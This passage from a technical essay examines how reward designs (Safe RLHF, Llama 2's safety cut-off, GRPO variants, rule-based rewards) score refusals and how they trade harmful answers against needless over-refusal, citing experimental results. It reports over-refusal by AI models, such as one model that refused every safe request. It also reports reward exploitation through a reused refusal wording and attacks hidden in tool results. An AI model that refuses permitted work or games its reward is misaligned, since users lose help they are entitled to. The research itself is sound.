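OpenAI's later safety reports suggest that it has kept the approach. The *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the safety measures as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), graders score answers to jailbreak attempts by whether they meaningfully facilitate harm, the threshold from the 2025 policy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) puts the main safety tests under the heading "Safe Completions". The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) use the same heading.

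Astra's main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within the safety policy. A hard refusal passes, so the measure corresponds to the safety score alone, and its name doesn't establish that the reward is still $h \times s$. OpenAI reports over-refusal separately. For GPT-5.6, it ran similar tests under the label "not_unsafe".

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra responds more safely to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer needless refusals. The biology results in the two system cards are more mixed. A perfect score in each row is 1.

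| Biology test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, severe risk | 0.900 | 0.961 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Safe answers, dual-use | 0.921 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| No over-refusal, benign | 0.848 | 0.696 | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, over-refusal nearly disappeared while safety on dual-use requests declined. Astra more than recovered that loss but needlessly refused slightly more often. So scoring outputs has not eliminated the trade-off, although Astra does better than GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on all three tests. OpenAI also changed its training data and jailbreak defenses over this period, so the table can't show how much the reward contributed.

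OpenAI taught Astra an additional, stricter boundary for cybersecurity, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. With this boundary on, the model refuses most of the dual-use help that the standard policy allows. A similar setting for biology makes the model apply safe completions to a wider range of dual-use prompts.

These settings make the decision depend again on who the user is. The original method judges an answer from the conversation alone, but an account's history can help distinguish the display crew from the bomb builder when their messages don't. OpenAI calls the cybersecurity setting an adjusted "refusal boundary", the term it used in 2025 for what safe-completion training was supposed to replace.

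### Similar rewards at other laboratories

Yuan and colleagues describe Anthropic's training for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six months before GPT-5, as similar in spirit to OpenAI's. Both methods favor the most helpful answer within policy, but only OpenAI's lets a large gain in helpfulness outweigh a small policy violation.

Other developers have combined safety and helpfulness scores in ways that give refusals quite different values. In its experiment on Qwen3-4B, the Qwen team rewarded both qualities but also deducted points for refusing, whereas OpenAI's formula lowers a refusal's reward only to the extent that it is unhelpful. Beacon gives 2/3 to a safe, honest but useless refusal, which would earn 0 under OpenAI's formula.

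## View four: limit harm separately and let the value of refusing follow

On the fourth view, the developer should set a limit on harm and train the model to be as helpful as it can within that limit. Helpfulness and harm are different quantities, so the developer should not fix in advance how much help makes up for how much harm. Multiplying an answer's safety score by its helpfulness score, as in safe-completion training, does fix this. The developer also doesn't choose a score for refusing the firework question. Refusing is worth more while the model is over the limit and less once it is under it.

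### Separate labels for help and harm

The best-known method of this kind is Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which a team at Peking University released in 2023. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which range from hate speech to animal abuse. The annotators then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

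One request was about how to become a serial killer. The first answer declined, and the second described the planning involved. The refusal was less harmful, but the other answer was more helpful. To choose an overall winner, an annotator must weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and people weigh them differently. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

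The reward model learns to predict helpfulness from the first set of comparisons. The cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons, with a higher cost for a more harmful answer, and from the safe and unsafe labels. Those labels give the cost $C$ a meaningful zero, the fixed point that a limit requires. The formula that turns score differences into preference probabilities here turns a cost into the probability that the answer is unsafe, so a cost of 0 corresponds to 50%. A cost model trained on comparisons alone distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones with only 55% accuracy, compared with 96% for the first version that also used the labels.

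### How the multiplier sets the break-even

Ideally, no answer would have a cost above 0. Dai and colleagues found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Training maximizes the average helpfulness reward $R$ on the condition that

$$\text{average } C \le -d$$

where the developer chooses $d$. The limit $-d$ was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

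To train under this condition, the team used the Lagrangian method, a standard technique for constrained problems. It combines the two scores into one, $R - \lambda C$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of a point of cost. After each step, the algorithm updates the price:

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha \lambda\,(\text{average } C + d)$$

The bracket is positive while the model is over the limit and negative once it is under, so the multiplier rises until the model meets the limit and then falls. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the multiplier changes.

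Suppose three answers to the firework question have the invented scores below. The cost depends on whether the cost model treats the request as innocent or dangerous, and $p$ is the probability of "dangerous".

| Answer | Helpfulness | Cost if innocent | Cost if dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| Partial answer | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Hard refusal | 0 | −2 | −2 |

With a multiplier of 1, the full answer's expected score is $6-8p$ and the refusal's is 2, so the break-even probability between them is 50%. With a multiplier of 2, the scores are $8-16p$ and 4, and the break-even is 25%. Including the partial answer gives these choices:

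| Multiplier | Full answer is best | Partial answer is best | Refusal is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p$ below 17% | $p$ above 17% | Never |
| 2 | $p$ below 8% | $p$ from 8% to 75% | $p$ above 75% |

The refusal position rises from 0.50 to 0.75, although the refusal's helpfulness and cost are the same in both rows. If the average cost stayed 2 points over the limit, the multiplier would take about 25 updates to go from 1 to 2 at the first round's speed of $\alpha = 0.01$.

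The multiplier can also fall too low. At 0.5, the full answer scores as well as the refusal even when $p$ is 100%. Safe RLHF penalizes harmful answers only while average harm is too high, and it never forbids a particular answer.

### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model, and ran the whole procedure three times. From the second round onward, they added prompts that researchers had used to attack the model successfully. Annotators labeled 53.1% of the original model's answers to the test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.5% after the third round.

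The final model was also more helpful. Human judges compared the models in pairs, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness, which implies that judges would prefer it about 89% and 80% of the time, respectively.

The team also tried seven fixed values in place of the moving multiplier. Very low and very high values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF on both. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, later used three Alpaca models to compare Safe RLHF with ordinary RLHF trained on single overall preferences. Safe RLHF's win rate against the starting model was 3 to 6 percentage points higher than ordinary RLHF's on helpfulness, and 0.4 to 6 points higher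 on harmlessness. Both the labels and the algorithm differed, so we can't tell which of them helped.

The evidence on refusals is thinner. Dai and colleagues say they want a model that is "willing to respond", and they acknowledge that a refusal can be safe and still useless, but their main results don't include a rate of needless refusals. Their examples suggest that training improved one refusal and possibly introduced a needless one. When a user asked for the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model declined but then suggested some weapons, while the final model declined and mentioned a crisis center. When a user asked for the advantages of restricting access to education, the second-round model listed some and the final model refused. Dai and colleagues treat the list as a failure, but a student preparing for a debate could reasonably ask for it.

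Researchers still build on this set-up. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the constrained objective as standard and reuses the team's reward and cost models.

### Llama 2's safety cut-off

Meta used a simpler rule for its chat models. In *Llama 2* (2023), one reward model scores safety, $R_s$, and another scores helpfulness, $R_h$. Training uses only one of the two scores for each answer:

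$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is flagged as risky, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

There is no multiplier here. Safety takes over completely when the prompt or the answer looks dangerous, and otherwise it has no influence. With invented scores for the firework question, the rule gives:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward if flagged | Reward if not flagged |
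|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Partial answer | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Evasive hedging | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Hard refusal | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

On a flagged prompt, usefulness adds nothing to the score, so the refusal and the evasive answer both score higher than a partial answer that is only slightly less safe. On an unflagged prompt, the partial answer scores highest by a wide margin. The evasive answer still scores higher than the full one, because the cut-off replaces the full answer's 0.90 with 0.10. If the safety model is wrong about the full answer, training favors a useless reply over a good one with no safety benefit.

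On Meta's safety test set, 11% of the answers below the cut-off were safe, and the cut-off missed 45% of the unsafe ones. The method therefore relies heavily on the flag on risky prompts.

Meta's safety model may have favored bare refusals less strongly than my table does. Under Meta's guidelines, answers were supposed to address the danger, explain the risks and then add information where possible. Meta also found that needless refusals became more common as it used more safety data, but even with all the data, they made up only about 0.05% of replies to ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a candy.

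### When safe answers pay for harmful ones

A model can meet a limit on average harm while still giving unsafe answers, because its safe answers bring the average down. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts, with harm scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is unsafe.

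For the same reason, a developer could loosen the limit considerably by adding harmless prompts, such as cooking questions, to the training data. If answers to harmless prompts have an average cost of −4 and make up half of the data, answers to harmful prompts can average 4 without breaking a limit of 0. If harmless prompts make up 80%, answers to harmful prompts can average 16.

Severity makes the problem worse. Ji and colleagues sorted the unsafe answers in their dataset into three levels:

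| Level | Typical harm | Share of unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Brief and slight harm to individuals, who recover without outside help | 13.5% |
| Moderate | Usually illegal, with serious harm to individuals or limited harm to groups; needs professional or government help | 72.5% |
| Severe | Widespread and lasting harm to groups; needs a national or international response | 14.0% |

The cost model, however, learns from answers labeled only "safe" or "unsafe". Its scores rise with severity as judged by human graders, but nothing in the training makes a severe harm score a hundred times as high as a minor one. If a severe answer scores 10 and a polite refusal scores −5, two refusals offset the severe answer, but no number of polite refusals makes up for the harm of a working pathogen recipe.

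Peng and colleagues respond by counting only costs above 0. Unsafe answers then add to the penalty and safe ones add nothing, so a safe answer can't offset an unsafe one. Their method, RePO, also trains purely for helpfulness on answers that are already safe. Safe RLHF scores a refusal with a cost of −10 above an equally helpful answer with a cost of −2, even though both are safe. RePO doesn't reward the refusal for its lower cost.

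| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe answers | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.9 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.4 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

The third row is a clear example of compensation, because the average cost is far below 0 even though almost a quarter of the answers are unsafe. The table may somewhat overstate RePO's lead, since the researchers trained it with the same kind of reward and cost models that they used to score the results. But GPT-4, which judged the models on other prompts, also rated more of RePO's answers safe, at 72% against 51% for Alpaca and 69% against 46% for Llama.

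*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) requires the probability of a standard refusal to stay above one threshold on every harmful prompt and below another on every safe prompt. Each training example has its own multiplier, and the method can relax a threshold, with a penalty, where the model can't meet it. The method uses supervised fine-tuning, so no refusal earns a reward, but the idea would also apply to training with rewards.

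Some methods still limit average harm rather than the harm in each answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that limits on single answers make training brittle, because the worst violation dominates it. It keeps the average limit but replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the model is over the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains against a pessimistic estimate of the average, then tests whether the finished model stays within the real limit. Under both methods, safe answers can still offset a rare catastrophe. A separate, much lower limit for severe harm might prevent this, but it would need a reliable detector. The classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on their severity labels recognized only 64% of the cases at the highest level.

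### A second limit, on refusals

Refusing everything is also the easiest way to stay under a limit on harm, and a large enough multiplier makes it the best policy. Defenders of the method answer that the multiplier falls once the model meets the limit, after which every unnecessary refusal reduces helpfulness without any benefit. That works only if the model can meet the limit. If the cost model rates almost every response as harmful, the multiplier keeps rising.

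A more direct safeguard is a second limit. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, used two limits, each with its own multiplier, to train a small model that reads images and text. One limit allowed harmful help on at most 10% of harmful requests, and the other allowed refusals on at most 10% of benign ones.

At first the limits barely worked, partly because of how GRPO calculates advantages. On a harmful request, the reward is $1-(1+\lambda)h$, where $h$ is the probability that the answer gives harmful help. Raising the multiplier $\lambda$ widens all the gaps between these rewards by the same factor, but GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the change. In Han's runs the multiplier climbed above 3 while harm stayed as high as without a limit. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes normalizing the reward and each cost separately before applying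 the multipliers.

The other fault was in the scorer, which estimated the refusal rate on benign requests at 18% when it was 2%. This error raised the multiplier on refusals, which pushed the model away from refusing and worked against the limit on harm. Han corrected the scores using a few hundred labeled answers.

| Training | Harmful answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 3.0% |
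| None, but with an instruction to decline harmful requests | 5.0% | 25% |
| Ordinary GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Two limits, uncorrected scorer | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Two limits, corrected scorer | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The method in the last row is about as safe as the simple instruction, with far fewer needless refusals. It needlessly refused about three more requests than ordinary GRPO, in a test with only 100 benign requests. On a larger set of 400, the rate of needless refusals was 1% to 2%.

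These results don't show that the second limit prevented over-refusal. With the corrected scorer, needless refusals never came near 10%, and the multiplier on them ended at zero. The ordinary reward already gave almost nothing for refusing a benign request, which was probably enough to discourage needless refusals. Han also sorted every training request into harmful or benign beforehand, so we can learn little from the experiment about the firework question.

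### Who chooses the limit

Critics can fairly say that the developer still decides how often the model refuses, but does it by setting the limit on harm instead of the refusal's score. Han's results with another scorer support this. As the limit tightened from 20% to 10% and then 5%, harmful answers to test prompts fell from 12.0% to 7.6% and 6.5%, and refusals of harmful requests rose from 40.9% to as much as 53.9%. Needless refusals stayed at 2% or 3%.

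Supporters reply that a limit is easier to choose well. An operator can say what share of harmful requests a model may help with, but has no obvious way to decide whether a refusal should earn 0.3 or 0.5. A limit also carries over better when other parts of the training change. With one of Han's scorers, a fixed multiplier of 2 worked about as well as the 10% limit (8.1% harmful answers against 7.6%), but with the other it did worse (9.7% against 7.1%). Han had found the value of 2 by first running the training with a limit.

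This advantage depends on the limit's units. Han's limits are rates that anyone can check by labeling answers. The limit of −3 in Safe RLHF is a score from one cost model, and another could score the same answers quite differently.

A shared multiplier also makes the model's response to one request depend on unrelated requests. If a developer adds a batch of difficult attack prompts to the training data and the model fails on them, the average harm score rises and so does the multiplier. The model then becomes more cautious about the fireworks question, although neither the question nor its risks have changed.

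## Is a ranking enough, or do the distances matter?

The limit of −3 in Safe RLHF means little without the cost model behind it, and the same is true of many rewards. A reward is ordinal if the developer trusts it only to put answers in the right order, and scalar if the developer also trusts the distances between the scores. Developers mostly agree that a harmful answer should score below a refusal, and a refusal below an answer that is both safe and helpful, but they agree much less on how far apart those scores should be.

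### What the order leaves open

If a harmful answer scores 0 and a helpful one scores 1, a refusal can score anything in between without changing the order. A refusal at 0.01 gives a break-even probability of harm of 99%, and a refusal at 0.99 gives 1%. Both scales rank the three outcomes the same way, but the first model would answer the firework question even when harm was almost certain, while the second would turn away nearly every display crew.

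The distances matter only when the model can't predict how an answer will be graded. When it can, a ranking is enough, because the model gives the highest-ranked answer.

### What a reward model's distances measure

A reward model trained on comparisons produces distances even though its training data contains only orders. Solving the standard formula for such models, known as the Bradley–Terry model, gives the difference in score from the probability $P$ that answer 1 beats answer 2:

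$$r_1 - r_2 = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The distance measures how consistently raters prefer one answer to another. It is 1.1 if they choose the first in 75% of comparisons, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%.

Suppose raters prefer a refusal to the firework specifications 99% of the time, and a safe, helpful answer to the refusal 75% of the time. The refusal is then 4.6 above the harmful answer and 1.1 below the helpful one, which puts its position at 0.81 and the break-even at 19%. If the raters are less expert and notice the danger in only 90% of comparisons, the break-even rises to 33%, although the fireworks are just as dangerous. Differences in severity can also disappear. If 99% of raters prefer a refusal to a lock-picking guide and 99% prefer a refusal to a pathogen recipe, both harmful answers are 4.6 below the refusal.

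Some developers use a fixed rule to pick the better answer in each pair, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same kind of answer then wins every time, so $P$ is 1 and the best-fitting distance is infinite. The distance the reward model learns then depends on details such as when its training stops. Pairs that compare violations by severity help with the order, but they don't show how much worse one violation is than another. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* tested its method with parts removed and found that most of the improvement in ordering came from adding examples of this kind.

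GRPO uses reward models' measurements of how good each answer is. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GOPO* that reward models are poor at making these measurements, though they are good at picking the better of two answers.

### A refusal in the middle of a GRPO group

Suppose a model answers the firework question eight times. A harmful answer scores 0, a refusal scores $m$, and a safe, helpful answer scores 1.

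If the group contains only two of these kinds, dividing by the standard deviation removes $m$. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, gives the advantages when $k$ of the $K$ answers are of the better kind as $\sqrt{(K-k)/k}$ for each of those and $-\sqrt{k/(K-k)}$ for each of the others. With six refusals and two harmful answers, the refusals get +0.58 and the harmful answers −1.73, whether $m$ is 0.1 or 0.9.

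If the group contains all three kinds, $m$ matters. With $h$ helpful answers, $f$ refusals and $d$ harmful ones, the average reward is $(h+fm)/(h+f+d)$. Training encourages the refusals when $m$ is above this average, which simplifies to

$$m > \frac{h}{h+d}$$

The number of refusals drops out. The table shows two groups in which a refusal scores 0.5.

| Group | $m$ must exceed | Helpful | Refusal | Harmful |
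|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 helpful, 3 refusals, 1 harmful | 0.8 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |
| 1 helpful, 3 refusals, 4 harmful | 0.2 | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |

The same score for the same refusal pushes the model away from refusing in the first group and toward it in the second.

The fraction $h/(h+d)$ is the share of attempted answers that turned out well, so this is the break-even rule with a small, noisy sample in place of a probability. If 40% of the model's attempts are harmful and a refusal scores 0.5, answering is the better policy. But in 32% of groups with five attempts, most are harmful, and training on those groups encourages refusal. These errors average out over many groups if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing gives some groups more weight than others, which can shift the balance between answering and refusing.

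The threshold also moves during training. As harmful answers disappear, it rises to 1, and training discourages any refusal that scores below 1. If the model can learn to answer the firework question safely every time, it should end up doing so whatever the value of $m$, so a ranking is enough. If 30% of its attempts remain harmful however long it trains, the threshold settles at 0.7, and the value of $m$ determines whether the model ends up answering or refusing.

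Some algorithms preserve the distances. In the variant of GRPO that Sabbaghi and colleagues used for safety training, the advantage $A$ is the reward minus the group's average, without the usual division by the standard deviation. An answer's weight in the objective is proportional to $e^{-A/\lambda}$, with $\lambda=0.2$ in the main experiments. In a group that averages 0.8, a needless refusal worth 0.1 has 33 times the weight of an average answer, and one worth 0.6 has 2.7 times the weight, even though either could rank last in its group.

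### OpenAI's hand-set weights

An experiment by Mu and colleagues shows what can happen when the distances change but the order doesn't. They normally fit the weights in their Rule-Based Rewards to a ranking, but here they set the weights of the five classes by hand: 1 for ideal answers, 1/3 for acceptable answers with flaws of style, −1/3 for both unacceptable and illogical answers, and −1 for disallowed content. One run used these weights, and another used weights ten times as large.

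Taken alone, the weights imply that refusing breaks even when it has a 40% chance of being correct. A correct refusal is rated ideal and a harmful answer disallowed, so refusing correctly gains 2 points over answering. A needless refusal is rated unacceptable, so it loses 4/3 of a point compared with an ideal answer. The break-even probability is $(4/3)/(4/3+2)$, or 40%, and multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change it.

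But the total reward also includes a score from the helpfulness model, which stayed on its old scale. In the invented bomb example, that model gave a brief refusal 1.0 and full instructions 3.0. With the original weights, both total 2.0, so the reward no longer favors refusing. With the weights multiplied by ten, the refusal totals 11 and the instructions −7. If the helpfulness scores for refusing and answering are also 1.0 and 3.0 on harmless requests, the break-even is 100% with the original weights and 46% with the larger ones. *GDEPO* (2026), which is not about refusals, proves the related result that GRPO can give a correct answer a negative advantage once a developer adds other rewards to the one for correctness.

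The results below are for OpenAI's medium-sized model. The paper's appendix appears to swap the safety and over-refusal headings in its results table, so the columns here follow its text.

| Training reward | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 15.1% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Fitted weights | 5.5% | 6.3% | 76.7% |
| Hand-set weights | 3.8% | 9.7% | 2.9% |
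| Hand-set weights, times ten | 1.4% | 12.3% | 67.5% |
| Human safety data | 0.7% | 24.7% | 93.8% |

Multiplying the weights by ten made the model more cautious, as expected from the calculation, but the rise in needless refusals is small enough to be noise. Style changed far more. With the original weights, a style flaw lowered the reward by 2/3 of a point, which a modest difference in the helpfulness score could outweigh. With the multiplied weights, it lowered the reward by 6.7 points.

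The real helpfulness scores must have differed less than my invented ones, since even the smaller weights made the model much safer. Fine-tuning on example answers also reduced unsafe answers, to 10.8% without any reward from the rules.

The fitted weights gave fewer needless refusals but more unsafe answers than either hand-set version. The fitted reward also gives weights to individual propositions, such as whether the answer contains an apology, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between the two hand-set runs, which differ only in scale.

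### Training on ranks alone

If the distances between a reward model's scores are unreliable, a developer can ignore them and use only the ranking. GOPO (Group Ordinal Policy Optimization) does this by giving the best answer in a group an advantage of +2 and the worst −2, with the others spaced evenly between them.

Choi and colleagues tested this on summaries, chat and instruction following, with models of up to eight billion parameters. GOPO matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many training steps. When GPT-5 compared summaries from the largest models at matching points in training, it picked GOPO's 52% to 61% of the time. For chat, the range was 46% to 59%. Part of the speedup may come from larger updates, since GOPO's average squared advantage is about 1.7 times GRPO's for groups of eight. None of the tasks involved refusing harmful requests.

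Ranks could cause trouble in safety training. Suppose a model gets a request for a nerve agent recipe and writes three refusals, scored 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, and one recipe, scored 0. GRPO gives the refusals advantages of +0.62, +0.58 and +0.53. GOPO gives them +2, +0.67 and −0.67, so training discourages the third refusal because the other two are slightly better worded.

Using ranks alone also fixes a position for refusals. If equally good answers share their average rank, a refusal gets a positive advantage only when the group contains more harmful answers than helpful ones, just as in GRPO when a refusal scores 0.5. A developer who uses ranks therefore gets, without choosing it, a break-even of about 50% for both small fireworks and pathogens.

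Counting wins in pairwise comparisons leads to the same midpoint. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) used this method to train agents that could stop a task by calling a refusal tool. The agent attempted each task four times, and a judge model compared every pair of attempts and picked the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earned 1 point for each win and half a point for each tie.

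In one experiment, the researchers replaced the comparisons with a judge that labeled each attempt "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Refusals of harmful tasks fell from 87% to 79%, which is within the range of 75% to 94% found across six repeats of the training with comparisons. Two other differences were clearer. Attacks hidden in tool results succeeded 44% of the time with labels and 33% with comparisons, and the score on harmless tasks that the agent didn't refuse was 0.54 with labels and 0.61 with comparisons. The experiment favors comparisons over a two-level label, but it doesn't show that they beat a graded score, which could also rank one acceptable attempt above another.

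Distances also mattered again once Agarwal and colleagues added other rewards to the wins. Correct formatting earned up to 2 points, as much as two wins for safer behavior.

Some options lie between ranks and plain scores. In *Range-GRPO*, Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) give each answer a range of plausible scores and put less weight on comparisons that involve a wide range. In their illustration, three answers score 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43. The middle answer is just below the average, so training would ordinarily discourage it. Its advantage turns positive once the method discounts comparisons with the uncertain top score. In safety training, the middle answer would often be the refusal. They tested the method on reasoning tasks, where it outperformed the methods they compared it with.

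*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) trains on partial orders drawn from several graders and allows for every full ranking that fits them. If one grader scored safety and another helpfulness, a redirection would rank above an equally safe hard refusal. A hard refusal and the full firework answer could not be ranked against each other, since one is safer and the other more helpful. This avoids inventing a distance between them, but it does not settle whether the model should answer or refuse.

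### When every answer in the group is bad

Comparing answers only with one another can also make a bad answer look good because the rest are worse. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found this in models that learned to judge which of two solutions to a coding or math problem was correct. The rewards were 1 or 0.5 for a right verdict and −1 or −2 for a wrong one. One wrong verdict earned −1 in a group that averaged −1.125, so training encouraged it for being 0.125 above the average. In one batch from early in training, 18% of all answers were wrong but scored above their group's average.

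A graded safety score can do the same. Suppose all eight answers to a request are harmful, but six are severe violations that score 0 and two are lesser ones that score 0.4. GRPO gives each lesser violation an advantage of +1.73. Chen and colleagues warn of this possibility in safety training. The model moves toward less harmful answers, but it also becomes more likely to write something the policy forbids. A reward with only two levels avoids this but gives no signal when every answer is unsafe.

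Garg and colleagues compare each answer with the group's average or a fixed threshold, whichever is higher, so an answer below the threshold never gets a positive advantage. Compared with GRPO, the models they trained this way on coding scored 1.6 percentage points lower on coding and 1.5 points higher on math. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) also compares answers with a fixed reference instead of the group's average. On grade-school math, this raised accuracy from 28.4% to 73.8% with groups of four, but only from 81.7% to 85.8% with groups of eight.

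In safety training, the threshold would have to lie above every harmful answer and below an acceptable refusal. If it equaled the refusal's score, training would never encourage refusing. A ranking of the sampled answers can't determine where the threshold belongs, because the ranking looks the same whether all eight answers are safe or all eight are harmful.

*AlphaAlign* (2025), which does concern refusals, runs into a similar problem on harmless requests. A refusal earns 0, and an answer earns a helpfulness score relative to its group. Below-average answers would get negative scores and rank below a refusal, so the method keeps the helpfulness score at 0 or above.

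### Getting distances from choices

The best argument for rankings is that people can compare two answers without sharing a scale. Agarwal and colleagues cite studies in which judge models agreed with people more often when comparing answers than when scoring them one at a time. A ranking also stays the same however the scale is stretched.

The argument for distances is that harms differ in size. Misuse of a small firework and misuse of a pathogen recipe both rank below a refusal, and a ranking alone can't give them different break-even points. Yuan and colleagues' formula also needs distances, since multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score makes no sense if the numbers are only ranks.

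Raters could supply the distances without naming any numbers. A developer could ask them to imagine 100 identical requests, ten of them from people who will misuse the answer, and to choose between answering all of them and refusing all of them. A rater who finds the two equally good has placed the refusal at 0.9. A rater who would refuse if ten people would misuse the answer, but answer if only five would, has placed it between 0.9 and 0.95. Raters would still be comparing two options, but the options would be policies, and they would probably disagree about them more than about whether bomb instructions are worse than a refusal. The reward models described so far learn from comparisons of single answers, which don't contain this information.

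## Do highly rewarded refusals cause over-refusal?

Developers can set separate rewards for refusing harmful requests, which is correct, and refusing safe ones, which is a mistake. The two rewards have different effects. Beacon and TARS both gave correct refusals the top reward, yet Beacon's models refused only about 1% of XSTest's safe questions, so a top reward for correct refusals doesn't have to cause over-refusal. The evidence against giving needless refusals a high reward is stronger.

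### A model that refused every safe request

To compare their rules with human feedback, Mu and colleagues asked annotators to sample four answers to each request and rate them from 1 to 7. If the request called for a refusal, a perfect refusal got 7 and disallowed content got 1. The annotators had been labeling similar requests for months, and the safety ratings made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data. The model they trained with this reward had a perfect safety score but also refused every safe request in the test.

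The instructions asked for varied answers but didn't state how many of the safe requests should have a refusal among their four answers. Only a third of them did, which left three times as many well-rated refusals as badly rated ones. As a result, the reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. To fix this, the team replaced one of the weaker answers to every safe request with a refusal from a hand-compiled list of about 50. The model they trained with the corrected reward no longer refused everything.

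The break-even formula explains only part of this failure. If a needless refusal scores just below a helpful answer, the break-even probability is close to zero, but a model that is sure a request is safe should still answer it. Mu and colleagues think the nearly equal scores made the reward easier to exploit. Suppose helpful answers average 0.90 and refusals average 0.85, but one wording of a refusal scores 0.95. The model can reuse that wording for every request but has to write each helpful answer from scratch.

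This experiment comes closer than any other on safety refusals so far to changing only the score of a needless refusal, because the team edited the ratings for safe requests and left the other ratings unchanged. But it compares only two reward models, one of them extreme, so it doesn't show what would happen if a needless refusal earned half as much as a helpful answer.

The team's other runs help separate the effect of the reward from that of the rest of the training. The table shows how OpenAI's medium-sized model changed during reinforcement learning. The columns again follow the paper's text, not its appendix headings.

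| Reward | Needless refusals before | Needless refusals after | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 2.7% | 4.4% | 15.1% |
| Repaired human data | 11.3% | 24.7% | 0.7% |
| Repaired human data and rules | 11.3% | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 10.0% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Helpfulness and rules, no safety examples in fine-tuning | 2.7% | 11.2% | 4.2% |

The two runs with repaired human data started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same requests, so only the reward differed. Needless refusals more than doubled in the run without the rules and fell in the run that used them. The reward clearly caused most of this 16-percentage-point gap. It's less clear how much came from the score for needless refusals, because the rules also changed the scores for harmful answers and for style, and unsafe answers became more common.

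The last two rows use the same reward but different starting models. The model that had seen ideal answers during fine-tuning refused more safe requests at first and fewer at the end. The fine-tuning data therefore made a difference of about 5 points.

### Changing the requests or the grader

Mu and colleagues also varied the ratio of requests that called for a hard refusal to requests that called for compliance. As with TARS, changing this ratio traded safety against over-refusal. In another test, showing the model more of the safety-related requests made it safer but slightly increased needless refusals. A high rate of over-refusal therefore doesn't prove that refusals score too high, because the mix of requests can also raise it.

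But training on more requests that call for refusal doesn't always make a model refuse more elsewhere. The model's replies about self-harm were initially poor in style, so the team raised the ratio of self-harm requests to safe requests from about 1:4 to roughly 1:1. The style improved, and the other measures of safety behavior didn't get worse. Self-harm requests call for a soft refusal, so they may give the model less practice in turning people away with a stock sentence.

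The test of grader size comes closer to testing the reward itself, because the researchers changed only the grader that checked the rules and kept the same medium-sized model and large helpfulness model. Larger graders made fewer mistakes on safe requests, and the models trained with them refused fewer of those requests.

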